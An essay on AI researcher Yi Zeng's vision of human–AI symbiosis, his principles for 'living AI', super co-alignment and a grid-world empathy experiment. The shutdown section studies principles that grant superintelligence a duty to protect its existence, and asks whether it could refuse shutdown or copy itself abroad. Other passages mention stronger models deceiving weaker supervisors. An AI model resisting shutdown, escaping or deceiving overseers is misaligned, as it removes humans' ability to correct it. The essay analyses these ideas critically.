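# Yi Zeng on Human–AI Symbiosis and AI Safety

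## Yi Zeng and the idea of a symbiotic society

Yi Zeng is a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who works on brain-inspired AI and on the ethics, safety and governance of AI. He argues that the ultimate aim of AI safety should be a symbiotic society, a lasting one that includes humans, animals, plants and future AI systems that he would count as a form of life. A different Yi Zeng publishes in the United States on the safety of language models.

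His argument belongs to the debate about alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit intended values. It mostly concerns two kinds of advanced system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans in all cognitive abilities, and superintelligence would surpass them in all of these. Anyone aligning such systems has to decide whose good the values should serve. An anthropocentric answer treats human interests as the centre or sole measure of value, so a forest matters only as far as people need it or care about it. An ecocentric answer values living things and ecosystems in their own right. Zeng leans towards the ecocentric answer, and he also asks what place AI itself would have.

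### Career and institutions

Zeng works at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he directs the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab. In CGTN's *What Lies Ahead As We Embrace AI?* (2024), an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster, he explained that brain-inspired AI takes its designs from the workings of the human brain and from evolution, whereas generative AI such as ChatGPT relies heavily on human data. According to Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*, a report on a lecture he gave at Peking University in November 2025, the film *Artificial Intelligence*, in which scientists try to build an emotional machine by modelling the brain, influenced him throughout his career. He added that he still thinks about humans' responsibilities towards AI.

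Zeng's first major policy text was the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), for which he was the lead drafter. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led their release, and Tsinghua University, Peking University and several research institutes endorsed them the same day. Most of the content is similar to that of European and American guidelines: AI research should serve humanity and conform to human values, and developers should keep improving the reliability and controllability of their systems. But the stated goal is AI that benefits "mankind and nature", and a clause on governance calls for cooperation under a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis", a phrase the document does not explain.

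Zeng is also the founding director of the Center for Long-term AI and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). He directs a Beijing laboratory for superalignment, the problem of aligning AI that is much more capable than the people overseeing it. The biography *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as a member of the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on AI, of expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and of two Chinese national committees on AI and on the ethics of science and technology. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, names him among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's AI safety institute.

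His main affiliation may have changed recently. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) still introduced him as a researcher at the Academy. In July, the news site Guancha introduced him as a chair professor at Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence and dean of Beijing-AISI, in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) (roughly, "Yi Zeng: the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed"). Besides developing the idea of a symbiotic society, he helps write rules for today's AI.

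### From human-centred to ecology-centred AI

In November 2020 Zeng spoke to the German Ethics Council, which advises Germany's government and parliament. A slide in his presentation, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, placed the world's visions of AI between two poles, "Human Centric" and "Ecology/Cosmos Centric". He credited "human-centered AI" to Stanford and Japan, "trustworthy AI" to the European Union's expert group, "human-compatible AI" to Berkeley and "friendly AI" to MIRI. Under "AI for sustainable development" he listed China's national governance committee, his own Beijing principles, the United Arab Emirates and the AI for Good programme. He went on to defend "harmonious AI", or AI for optimizing symbiosis.

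Zeng concluded that the various sets of AI principles complete one another. He had counted at least 76 sets by the end of October 2020 and found that none covered more than 70 percent of the detailed topics. Another slide showed machines becoming more human and humans becoming more mechanical, until both arrive at what he called "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings". So in 2020 he was already presenting the idea that some future AI would be alive, alongside the ecological idea. The two are separable, since a person can care about wetlands for their own sake and still regard every computer as just a tool.

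The *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation* (2022), available on the website of the AI ethics centre that Zeng directs, focus almost entirely on the ecological half. They say that AI development "should shift away from anthropocentrism towards a more ecocentric approach" and describe humans and all other organisms as common inhabitants of the planet. They ask developers to avoid destroying habitats or disturbing the climate through excessive energy use, and to assess and publish the harm that AI does to biodiversity.

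The principles are more ecocentric in some passages than in others. They begin with the ecocentric claim that the life of every living being deserves respect. The next sentence, however, recommends biodiversity as the basis for humanity's own survival and development, and the endangered organisms singled out for protection include those with "close emotional connections with humans". Both are human reasons for looking after nature. The drafters also required "meaningful human control" over AI used in conservation and made humans responsible for its negative effects. AI appears only as a tool for monitoring and protecting other species, not as one of the inhabitants.

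Zeng brought safety and symbiosis back together in a later talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, given in 2023 or after. A red line is an action or capability that must stay off limits to AI or the people building it. He described drawing these lines as the passive side of the work and optimizing symbiosis as the active side. He wrote that alignment with human values is "not enough" for a symbiotic society, and that human values must themselves be able to change. He considered aligning AI with humans very hard, but still relatively easy compared with aligning humans with the future, because a self-evolving AI can adapt quickly while human minds evolve slowly.

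That reverses the usual view of alignment, in which only the machine adapts, and it adapts to human values. The 2023 symbiosis principles grew out of this idea, as did super co-alignment, Zeng's proposal that humans and superintelligence adjust to values they shape together. Yet the red lines in the same talk include giving up "meaningful and sufficient human control". Zeng had become more ambitious about the future relationship between humans and AI, but he still demanded the control that he had helped to write into the Beijing principles.

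### Tool, partner or enemy

The German slides also contain the simplest version of his thinking about the future, a diagram of three possible roles for AI: tools, partners, and competitors or enemies. When he described it to CGTN (2024), it was a triangle with the tool at the top, the "quasi-member of society" on the left and the enemy on the right. He expected AI to remain a tool in the short term and thought it could become a quasi-member in the long run. The CGTN article cites a precedent for the term in the 2017 ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which said AI would have to abide by the same ethical rules as humans to become a member or quasi-member of society.

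Zeng considers current AI systems tools because he thinks they process information without understanding it. He gave the German Ethics Council the example of software that plans routes for Chinese food-delivery riders. When some riders delivered faster, the system required the same speed from the rest and fined those who were late, which pushed people to ride dangerously. Nobody had designed the system to endanger riders, but it did not understand what going faster meant for a person in traffic, or what it is to kill someone.

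An AI partner would need moral capacities as well as planning ability. In an interview with a People's Daily commentator, excerpted by China Daily, Zeng said that a superintelligence should ideally develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism on its own, instead of depending only on rules imposed from outside. In the *Safety Redlines* talk, he described the enemy as an AI that evolves to exploit human limitations, to change its goal, or to deceive or destroy humans without their noticing. In an interview before the lecture that Yenching Academy reported, he said that whether AI becomes a partner or an enemy depends less on technical advances than on how people choose to build it now.

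In that lecture he used ants to illustrate how a superintelligence might treat humans. Asked about ants, a generative AI model usually lists ways to use them, such as medicine, a jam ingredient or feed. Zeng blamed this on a human habit of sorting the world into users and things used. Humans have overwhelming power over ants and seldom think of protecting them, and a superintelligence might have the same relation to humans. The analogy works well as a warning, but it is a weaker reason to expect that kinder humans would get a kinder AI, because a superintelligence need not copy the way people treat insects. It might do so if it learned its values from human conduct, and then the example people set would matter a good deal.

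He has not always classified AGI the same way. In both sets of slides, he groups it with superintelligence as living "becomings", but in the People's Daily interview he described AGI as an information-processing tool and kept the phrase "life-like entity" for superintelligence. The difference matters in practice because AGI would presumably come first, and a society ready to welcome it as a member will write different rules from one that regards it as equipment.

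### Harmony and *gongsheng*

Zeng draws on several traditions for the partner role. He traces "optimizing symbiosis" to Confucian harmony, which he dates to about 500 BCE, and illustrates it with a phrase from the *Book of Documents*, a Confucian classic, that roughly means crossing the water together with one heart. He renders it as "Being on Noah's ark for a shared future". In his account, harmony widens in stages, from self, family and government to different peoples and countries, and then to humans and AI.

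He sets it alongside the Japanese idea of *wa*, a peaceful unity within a group whose members put the continuation of the community above their personal interests, and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which he sums up as "I am because we are". A person with Ubuntu feels diminished when others suffer humiliation or oppression. Zeng (2021) added South Korea to the list and suggested that this shared understanding could inspire harmonious coexistence between humans and AI. In the later talk, his models for the character of AGI and superintelligence were the exemplary person of Confucianism, the Taoist of pure soul and the awakened one of Buddhism. He also cited Wang Yangming (1472–1529), who taught that people have an innate knowledge of good and evil and that knowing and acting are one.

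These sources show that harmony is a serious ideal in several cultures, with a long history of argument behind it. They are weaker evidence that harmony should include AI. *Wa* and Ubuntu, as Zeng presents them, describe how members of a community should treat one another, so they apply only after someone has decided who the members are. Zeng himself makes the final extension, from peoples and countries to machines. *Wa* also involves conformity, as his slide acknowledges, and it matters who has to conform. Zeng answered with a motto, "Be in Harmony, yet be different!"

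The Chinese word for symbiosis is *gongsheng*, which Japanese writes with the same characters and reads as *kyōsei*. Song and Zhan (2024) explain in *Gongsheng Across Contexts* that the word translates the biological term but is also used more widely for a world of beings that exist within one another and change together, which they call "co-becoming". Biology supports part of this view. Human health depends on gut bacteria, and some biologists therefore doubt that a human being is a single self-contained organism. But when Heinrich Anton de Bary coined "symbiosis" in 1878, he meant only that different organisms live together, and the term covers parasites as well as partners that benefit each other. Symbiosis therefore need not be good for both sides, and in Zeng's slogan that meaning has to come mostly from the word "optimizing".

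### Do Western countries see AI as an enemy?

In the diagram of the three roles, Zeng wrote "Most Countries in Western Society" next to "Competitors/Enemies". He kept the label in the later talk and cited no evidence for it in either set of slides. He also did not say whether he meant governments, the public, or the people who write about AI.

The label fits poorly with Zeng's own 2020 map when applied to governments and institutions. The map's Western entries have names such as "responsible", "trustworthy" and "beneficial" AI, which express hopes for a tool that serves people well. Japan, the source of one of his models of harmony, shares the "human-centered AI" entry with Stanford.

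Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, examined a larger collection of such documents, the more than 100 sets of principles in Linking AI Principles, a database that Zeng's group built. Younas, who like Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found that frameworks from Europe, Japan, China, Canada and large technology firms share concerns such as fairness, privacy, safety, accountability and human dignity. This is only moderate evidence against a sharp East–West split, because Younas interpreted the database's keywords without a statistical test, and institutions that publish AI principles are unlikely to call AI an enemy, whatever their staff believe.

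Younas's discussion of stories gives Zeng more support. Younas says that the picture of AGI as a rival species that might subjugate or eliminate humanity is strongest in Western writing about technology, while Confucian, Islamic, African and Indigenous traditions often treat the arrival of a powerful being as a moral test or a renewal. Some of the examples are doubtful, such as the Dajjal of Islamic eschatology, a great deceiver whom believers have good reason to fear. A theme can also be prominent among Western writers without being the view of most Western countries.

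Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equal worldwide, and that often the same people feel both. People in Asia and Latin America are more excited, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62 percent of Britons said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50 percent across the 32 countries. Only 29 percent were excited, compared with an average of 51 percent. In the Pew Research Center report *How People Around the World View AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found that more people were concerned than excited across the countries they surveyed.

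Mood therefore differs by region in the direction Zeng would expect, but the regional groups differ from his. Latin America's mood is similar to Asia's, and Ipsos places Britain in an anxious group of English-speaking countries, which is much narrower than the West.

Being nervous about AI is also different from seeing it as an enemy, which means believing it has aims of its own that conflict with ours. The Ipsos question is about products and services, which Zeng calls tools, and people can be nervous about a tool because it might take a job, leak private data or fail. The share of people who are nervous therefore doesn't show how many see AI as an enemy. Nor does the share who are excited show how many want AI as a partner, since they may just like a useful product. These surveys are useful for comparing countries on the same question and tracking changes, such as the eight-point fall in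 British excitement since 2025. Testing Zeng's claim would take a survey that asked people in many countries which of his three roles they expect AI to play, now and in the long run.

Experts on both sides of the divide plainly share a fear of AI, and Zeng is one of the clearest examples. In April 2026, he and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal on Capitol Hill, at a meeting convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. The four jointly warned of existential risks from AI, according to Xue's institute at Tsinghua (I-AIIG, 2026). At the World Peace Forum in Beijing that July, Zeng said humans must never forget their responsibility to control AI, according to Guancha.

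## What humans and AI would owe each other

*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) describes who would belong to a symbiotic society and what its members would owe one another. The principles would give some AI systems rights against humans. Zeng helped write them three years before he told the World Peace Forum that humans must control AI. He and his co-authors expect that humans will probably lose their place at the top of the "intelligence pyramid", and they present the principles as preparation for that change, open to revision as new kinds of life appear.

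### Nine forms of life

The society would have at least nine kinds of member. Humans, other animals and plants already exist. Two more kinds would develop from humans: people who extend their minds with technology such as brain–computer interfaces, and digital humans, whom future technology would create by copying a person's mind into a computer. AGI and superintelligence would develop from machines, and the last two kinds are artificial animals and artificial plants. Zeng, Lu and Sun exclude today's AI, which they class as "machine intelligence", a lifeless tool that serves the members.

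They state that AGI and superintelligence are alive but offer no test of life, and both terms refer only to a level of intelligence. An AI system would therefore change from equipment to a member by becoming more intelligent, although a plant qualifies as a member without that kind of intelligence.

Five of the nine make up the "human-based" core: ordinary humans, augmented humans, digital humans, AGI and superintelligence. Only these five have duties, though animals and plants receive protection.

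### Three sets of duties

Eleven principles apply to AGI and superintelligence. Several are instructions to AI's designers, such as to give it consciousness, emotions, empathy and altruism. Zeng, Lu and Sun want conscious AI because they think a being that truly understands its situation will make safer decisions. Under other principles, living AI must not harm humans or stand by while they come to harm, unless protecting them would endanger human society. It must also keep people's private information private, comply with the law, follow human morality as far as possible, and help humans become augmented or digital if they explicitly need it to.

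Some of the principles resemble Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm, and require it to protect its own existence. But Asimov's robots must also obey human orders. Under the principles, a superintelligence would have to obey the law, but not every person who gave it an instruction.

The six principles for humans include respecting life, avoiding prejudice against other intelligent beings, and not doing to other forms of life what humans would not want done to themselves. Humans must also check the AI they help to build. Five shared principles cover respect for one another's autonomy and for different kinds of intelligence, cooperation, mutual trust, and care for the environment.

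Four clauses ask much more of humans than ordinary AI ethics does:

- Humans must respect the privacy of AGI and superintelligence, provided the AI poses no "actual challenge to human safety". Where its private affairs concern humans, the AI must explain itself well enough to earn their trust.
- AGI and superintelligence "need to protect their existence", as long as this does not endanger the existence of humans or other intelligent beings. The exception is an AI that has broken the law and that a legal decision has condemned.
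- All five core members should take part in developing the society's "principles, norms, and laws".
- Humans should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as "life groups" just because humanity as a whole would gain from it. The only exception is when the continued existence of the two groups poses "an extreme existential risk" to humans.

Zeng, Lu and Sun propose looser protection for animals and plants. They say humans should promote biodiversity and look for alternatives to using other species, but may still practise "humane and sustainable exploitation" of them. They give no similar permission to exploit AGI or superintelligence.

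### A shutdown on suspicion

Suppose a superintelligence runs a country's electricity grid and has never broken a law. Its engineers notice something in its planning that makes them think it is preparing to seize control. They can't prove this, but they want to switch the system off.

Humans who suspected a superintelligence of planning a takeover would probably start by inspecting it. The duty to check and verify AI supports this, but the privacy clause lets them override its privacy only if it poses an actual challenge to safety. They may need to read its private reasoning to find out whether that condition is met. They can also demand an explanation, and the principle of mutual trust calls for "an appropriate degree of transparency", but a superintelligence that was planning a takeover could presumably give a convincing false explanation.

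Whether the engineers may switch off a superintelligence depends partly on how many others exist. The clause on survival protects groups of AI, so it does not apply to the loss of one superintelligence among many. If this is the only one, the engineers would be ending a whole form of life and would need to show an extreme existential risk. Zeng, Lu and Sun do not say how sure humans must be of that risk. A one-in-ten chance of a takeover might count as an extreme risk, or as a risk that nobody has established. Read literally, the exception for extreme risk also requires AGI and superintelligence to be dangerous together, though this may be loose drafting.

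The superintelligence has duties too. It has broken no law, so the exception to self-protection does not apply and it should try to survive, but it must not harm anyone in the process. Is it allowed to refuse to shut down, take the engineers to court, or copy itself to a data centre abroad? Copying itself might injure nobody, but it would end the humans' ability to switch it off.

A government could try to settle the matter by passing a law that allows shutdown on suspicion, which the AI would have to obey. But under the principles, AGI and superintelligence should take part in making the laws, so the suspected AI, or others like it, would help write this one. The principles call for the parties to reconcile their interests through empathy and altruism, but include no voting rule or procedure for a deadlock.

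The rule against doing to others what humans would not want done to themselves offers a possible solution. Few people would accept execution on suspicion, but many accept quarantine or detention before trial. By that standard, the engineers could pause the system but not delete it. The principles do not distinguish between pausing and deletion, although a pause might leave a computer program unchanged. Letting a court order a temporary suspension on reasonable suspicion would fit most of the clauses. It would not help if the court could not understand the evidence, or if the suspicion never went away.

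As written, the clauses favour the superintelligence, much as the presumption of innocence favours a human defendant. That presumption works partly because one defendant can rarely endanger everyone while the court decides. In China Daily, Zeng advised slowing development and laying the groundwork for safety first. That makes such a case less likely to arise but does not settle how to decide it.

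### From imposed values to shared ones

The 2023 principles describe how living AI should behave, but contain little about how to make it do so. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues address this problem in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025). They argue that humans will not be able to oversee superintelligence well enough, that values imposed on it will not last, and that humans and AI must therefore shape their values together.

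The argument about oversight starts from a common practice, in which developers align a model by having people judge its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. This fails once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. One alternative is to have weaker AI supervise stronger AI. In one experiment, researchers supervised GPT-4 with a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 and still recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues accept the result but warn that a stronger model could deceive its weaker supervisor without anyone noticing, and that a real superintelligence might resist supervision or see no reason to keep learning from a weaker supervisor. These are good reasons for doubt, but they do not prove that oversight must fail, and no superintelligence exists to test it on.

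The claim that imposed values will not last is more speculative. Zeng and colleagues see "no reasonable logic" by which AGI or superintelligence would keep conventional human values, because it would be both able and willing to improve on them. They also expect it to demand privacy, dignity and a right to exist. The weak point is the assumption that it would be willing, since being able to change its values would not make it want to. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her children would refuse it, because she loves them. A superintelligence that cared about people might protect that concern in the same way. Zeng and colleagues think current methods only make an AI's behaviour fit the rules and don't give it any concern for people, so on their view it would have no such concern to protect.

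Their two-part plan for reaching shared values includes external oversight, which means evaluating, correcting and limiting an AI system from outside. Automated tools would look for cases where the AI's values differ from people's, explain the cause and correct the fault, but humans would make the final decisions. The tools would also show people what the AI values, so that people could adjust their own values where necessary.

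Intrinsic alignment means giving the AI its own motives to act well. It begins with the AI's sense of self, which includes perceiving its own body, gaining experience, and knowing its abilities and how its actions affect others. From there the AI would develop theory of mind (the ability to infer what others believe, want or feel) and affective empathy (sharing others' feelings). Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition to grow out of these abilities, followed by moral reasoning and altruistic behaviour.

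They take this sequence from the evolution of mammals. Drawing on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, they trace morality to mothers' care for their young, which gradually widened to mates, relatives and groups. Fear of separation and pleasure in approval helped sustain it. A machine has no such history, so its designers would have to create deliberately what natural selection produced over a very long time. Early studies have tried parts of the idea in simple artificial agents.

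In the plan, human oversight and the AI's own understanding make up for each other's weaknesses. Theory of mind helps an AI understand what people need, but it also helps the AI deceive them, so humans still have to monitor the AI. Rules cannot cover every situation, so the AI needs to understand why harm matters. When values conflict, an AI's idea of justice may differ from what people would choose, so humans should set the priorities.

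Zeng and colleagues want to start now, while AI is still controllable, and they compare the work to teaching a child. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that our fate could depend on a superintelligence in the same way. They reply that humans can shape the AI they build, whereas gorillas have no effective way to shape human behaviour.

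But empathy that engineers build into an early system comes from humans, just as rules do. If a superintelligence can throw out the rules, perhaps it can throw out the empathy too. The comparison with a child partly answers this objection. People do not choose the values they grow up with, but they keep many of them because they come to regard them as their own. The proposal depends on machines doing the same, and nobody yet knows whether they would.

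### Does AI know good from evil?

Zeng thinks poorly of current alignment methods partly because of an argument from Wang Yangming and René Descartes. Late in life, Wang summed up his teaching in four sentences. In Tu's translation in *An Inquiry into Wang Yang-ming's Four-Sentence Teaching*, the mind in itself contains neither good nor evil, and both appear once intentions become active. The faculty of *liangzhi*, or innate moral knowing, knows good and evil. Doing good and removing evil is "the rectification of things".

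Zeng and colleagues apply the first three sentences to AI. Before training, an AI has neither good nor evil in it, and training on human data gives it both. Human feedback is then meant to teach it to know one from the other. They think this fails because knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self. They argue that Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" is sound when I say it of myself, but that "you think, therefore you are" is not. They conclude that a machine can think only if its builders give it a sense of self as a foundation.

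Wang's best support for this is his view that knowing and acting are one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming*, he held that people who "know" what is right but fail to do it do not yet know it, and that only someone who has felt pain knows what it is. By that standard, a chatbot may know nothing about cruelty even if it can recite every rule against it.

The four sentences fit AI less well. As Tu explains, Wang also called the mind in itself "supremely good". He meant that it lies beyond the ordinary contrast between good and evil, which is very different from the blankness of an untrained network. His disciples disagreed about whether the other three sentences should also go beyond good and evil. Zeng's engineers would also have to build *liangzhi* into AI, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming (1472—1529)*, Wang thought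 everyone is born with it and nobody acquires it by learning. People only have to clear away the selfish desires that obscure it.

Descartes offers Zeng even less certain support. His argument shows that a thinker can be sure of its own existence, but not that thinking requires a sense of self, which is the claim Zeng needs. If nobody can establish from outside that a machine thinks, nobody can establish that it doesn't, and the same is true of other people. The argument therefore supports uncertainty about whether today's AI thinks more than it supports denial. It also creates a problem for Zeng's future AI, because engineers could build a system with a sense of self and still be unable to tell whether it understood good and evil or only behaved as if it did.

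### Who has the final say?

Zeng's symbiotic society is less anthropocentric than most AI policy, but others go further. In *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok (2025) argue that moral thinking about AI should start from the biosphere, meaning all the ecosystems that support life on Earth. They point out that AI depends on physical resources such as lithium, whose extraction uses huge amounts of water and can permanently damage the local ecosystem.

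By comparison, Zeng, Lu and Sun remain fairly human-centered. Their core is "human-based", and they describe AGI and superintelligence as inspired by human intelligence. They ask the core members to protect the climate and the natural world. But living AI would need electricity, metals and water, and they give no rule for choosing between a growing population of AIs and a wetland. They also want AGI and superintelligence to "regulate and constrain" life forms that cannot understand morality. Taken literally, this could mean stopping a wolf from hunting a deer, where most ecocentric thinkers would not intervene.

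Wang Yangming's philosophy could have provided a broader foundation. He believed that the human mind forms one body with everything in the world. As evidence, he described the distress people feel when they see a child about to fall into a well, a frightened bird, an uprooted tree or even a broken tile. If he was right, a machine would not have to be alive to deserve some concern.

In the 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues want external oversight to include a "human-centered ultimate decision". They also want a superintelligence that remains "fundamentally human-centric" and puts human interests first in moral dilemmas. Yet they expect AGI and superintelligence to replace human-centred values with new ones, and they say humans should change their values to fit the symbiotic society.

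Suppose a superintelligence concludes that the shared values forbid raising animals for meat, and most humans disagree. The paper supports leaving the final decision to humans, in which case the farms stay open and the AI has only given advice. But it also supports the opposite answer, that humans may have to give way because the values are shared.

One way to reconcile human control with joint value-making is to see control as an early stage. Zeng and colleagues apply joint value-making only to AGI and superintelligence, because lesser systems could not take part in it. They also want safeguards that change as AI develops. So humans could be in charge now, while AI is a tool, and later share authority with AI that had earned it. This reading fits Zeng's practical work well and explains how he can draw red lines for today's systems while planning a partnership with future ones.

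It leaves part of the conflict unresolved, because the paper gives humans the final decision in the oversight of superintelligence as well as today's AI. It also does not explain who would decide that the time had come to share power, or how they would know. Humans could keep the final say for as long as they liked if the handover required their agreement, but that say would mean little if a superintelligence could revise the values without their agreement.

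"Human-centric" could also refer to care rather than authority. A superintelligence might give special weight to human welfare, as a good doctor does with a patient, without doing everything humans say. This would fit Zeng's hope that it will respect humanity while discarding human selfishness. But giving humans the final decision gives them authority, so under this reading Zeng would have to drop that part of the plan, or at least put an end date on it.

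Zeng and colleagues write that there would be "no guarantee" that AGI and superintelligence would live in harmony with humans, and that failure on either side would mean failure overall. They argue that if humans did manage to align with the shared values, AI would have "good reasons" to live in harmony with them. Good reasons may not motivate an AI, however, and the plan still relies on intrinsic alignment to make it care.

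### Can people live in symbiosis with a machine?

A human-centred critic could object to the whole idea of AI as a partner. Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi do not discuss Zeng in *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI*, but two of their arguments apply to him. They argue that symbiosis is a relationship between living things, and that current AI lacks the drive to go on existing, which is essential to life. ChatGPT can improve at a task, but not for its own good. They think this gap may be impossible to close.

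They also argue that people construct symbiosis through how they design and use technology, rather than discovering it as a fact about a machine. An ethical assessment should therefore trace the human choices and responsibility behind a system. In Zeng's example of the delivery riders, that would mean asking who set the targets, who approved the fines and who profited from them before asking what the software understood.

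Zeng can accept much of this. He agrees that today's AI is lifeless, and his principles for living AI do not apply to it. He also says humans are responsible for checking the AI they create. Carnevale and colleagues acknowledge that human-centred ethics can be criticised for speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species, and they see value in humans and machines evolving together.

The argument about responsibility remains strong when applied to future AI, because once a superintelligence has duties of its own, the company that built it can blame the superintelligence. Zeng, Lu and Sun do not say how a court should divide liability between the two.

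Zeng's best reply about the drive to exist is that AGI and superintelligence would have it, unlike current systems, because his principles call for them to be conscious and to protect themselves. But a rule requiring self-protection is not a desire to live, and a critic could say that the AI was still only following its design. Engineers could answer that by giving the AI a real desire to survive, which would make it a better candidate for symbiosis but also much harder to switch off.

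## Research that follows from the idea

Intrinsic alignment is Zeng's plan to give AI its own motives to act well. His groups have tried out parts of it in robots and small simulated agents, and they also test commercial language models for dangerous behaviour. The work on agents comes directly from his ideas about the self and empathy, while the testing is closer to what other safety organisations do.

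### From self-perception to moral decisions

In the *Safety Redlines* talk, Zeng said he wants to build a moral AI in stages, starting with a sense of self, then theory of mind and affective empathy, and finally moral decisions. Early on, the AI also has to learn to tell itself apart from others.

He illustrated the early steps with his group's studies. These include a robot model of self-recognition in a mirror (2017), a model of theory of mind (2020), and a model of the rubber hand illusion (2023), in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. A robot model of pain (2022) runs on a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons communicate in timed pulses, as biological neurons do.

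Each study covers one step, and success at one step doesn't show that the step leads to the next. For example, a robot can recognise itself in a mirror by matching the movements it sees to the commands it has just sent to its motors, which doesn't require caring about anyone.

### Smashing the vat

A later experiment tried to produce altruism from theory of mind in a single agent. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes its scenario from a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in.

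Their agent moves around a grid of seven squares by five, with walls, a goal and some vats. In some layouts a person is trapped in a vat. The agent can move, wait or smash, and one smash breaks every vat next to it. It earns 1.00 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for each step. These rewards give it no incentive to rescue anyone or to spare a vat. If the agent steps into a vat, it stays stuck until the episode ends. Tong and colleagues included this rule so that the agent could share the trapped person's experience.

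While it explores, the agent also learns how well it could do in 30 imagined worlds, which work exactly like the real one except that each has its own random rewards. For each imagined world *i*, the agent uses its moves in the real grid to learn a value *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*), which estimates how much reward it could obtain after taking action *a* in state *s*.

The random rewards stand in for the many things an agent might want. Nobody can mend a broken vat, so smashing one puts some states permanently out of reach, along with any rewards attached to them. The side-effect penalty measures such losses by comparing each action with doing nothing (∅), averaged over the *N* imagined worlds:

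$$R_{nse}(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\min\bigl(0,\;Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr)\right|$$

The empathy incentive uses the same values, but the agent works them out from the other person's position. It counts gains as well as losses:

$$R_{emp}(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Q_i(s^{others},a)-Q_i(s^{others},\varnothing)\bigr)$$

An agent that has been stuck in a vat has learned that it can reach very little from inside. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the imagined worlds are worth an average of 2 to someone in a vat and 9 to someone outside. Smashing the vat then earns the agent an empathy reward of 7. Its total reward is the task reward, minus the penalty, plus the empathy reward, with weights that the researchers choose.

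Tong and colleagues trained the agent in six layouts, then removed parts of the reward to see what each part did. The table gives results from four of the layouts as proportions, averaged over the last 100 training episodes.

| Layout | Measure | Task reward only | Task + penalty | Task + empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicVatGoalEnv (empty vat on the short route) | Vats left | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
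| BasicHumanVatGoalEnv (person in a vat on the short route) | People rescued | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| SideHumanVatGoalEnv (person off the route) | People rescued | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| SmashAndDetourEnv (rescue needs a detour) | People rescued | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| SmashAndDetourEnv | Vats left | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.561 | 0.519 |

The clearest result is in SideHumanVatGoalEnv, where the agent went from never rescuing the person to almost always doing so, even though the rescue took it out of its way. In BasicHumanVatGoalEnv, the agent with only the task reward rescued the person 98.7 percent of the time because the vat stood on its shortcut, so a high rescue rate in that layout does not show that an agent is trying to help.

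The penalty worked less consistently. It saved nearly all the vats in the simplest layout but only two-thirds in another layout with no one to rescue. In SmashAndDetourEnv, slightly fewer vats survived with the full reward than with empathy alone, although the penalty is meant to protect them. This difference may be chance, since the table has no margins of error. Tong and colleagues present a path on which the agent walks further to avoid breaking an extra vat, but the averages don't show that the penalty helped in that layout.

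They also compared their agent with an earlier one, Empathy DQN, which evaluates other people's situations by its own task. Empathy DQN rescued people close to its route but did badly when a rescue needed a detour. Random rewards avoid that problem because they don't depend on the other person wanting to reach the agent's goal.

### Whose motive is it?

Tong and colleagues call the agent's motivation intrinsic because the environment does not reward rescue. But they wrote the formula for empathy and chose its weight. When they set both weights to 1, the agent sometimes smashed empty vats to save time. They also gave the agent a complete view of the grid, with its own position and the other person's already in separate channels, so in effect they did the early steps of Zeng's sequence for it.

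The agent also can't rewrite its reward, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable system would keep its empathy. Zeng's plan depends on superintelligence doing so.

The setting is also tiny. The trapped person never moves or objects, and always benefits from rescue. The incentive measures how many options someone has, which can differ from what they want. A person sitting in a bath has fewer options than a person standing in the hall, so an agent with this reward might well break the bath to free someone who wants to stay in it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the environment is too simple. They also acknowledge that their mechanism does not require the agent to understand human morality, so by the standard Zeng takes from Wang Yangming, the agent does good without knowing it.

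Even so, the experiment shows that an agent can use what it learned from its own experience to estimate someone else's situation, and that this estimate can change what it does. The method only needs a way to apply the agent's own values to someone else. It doesn't need a network that resembles the brain, since it worked with both ordinary and spiking neurons.

Tong and colleagues suggest using large language models in future work. That would be a harder test, because a language model has never been trapped in a vat and would have to learn from text what being trapped means to a person.

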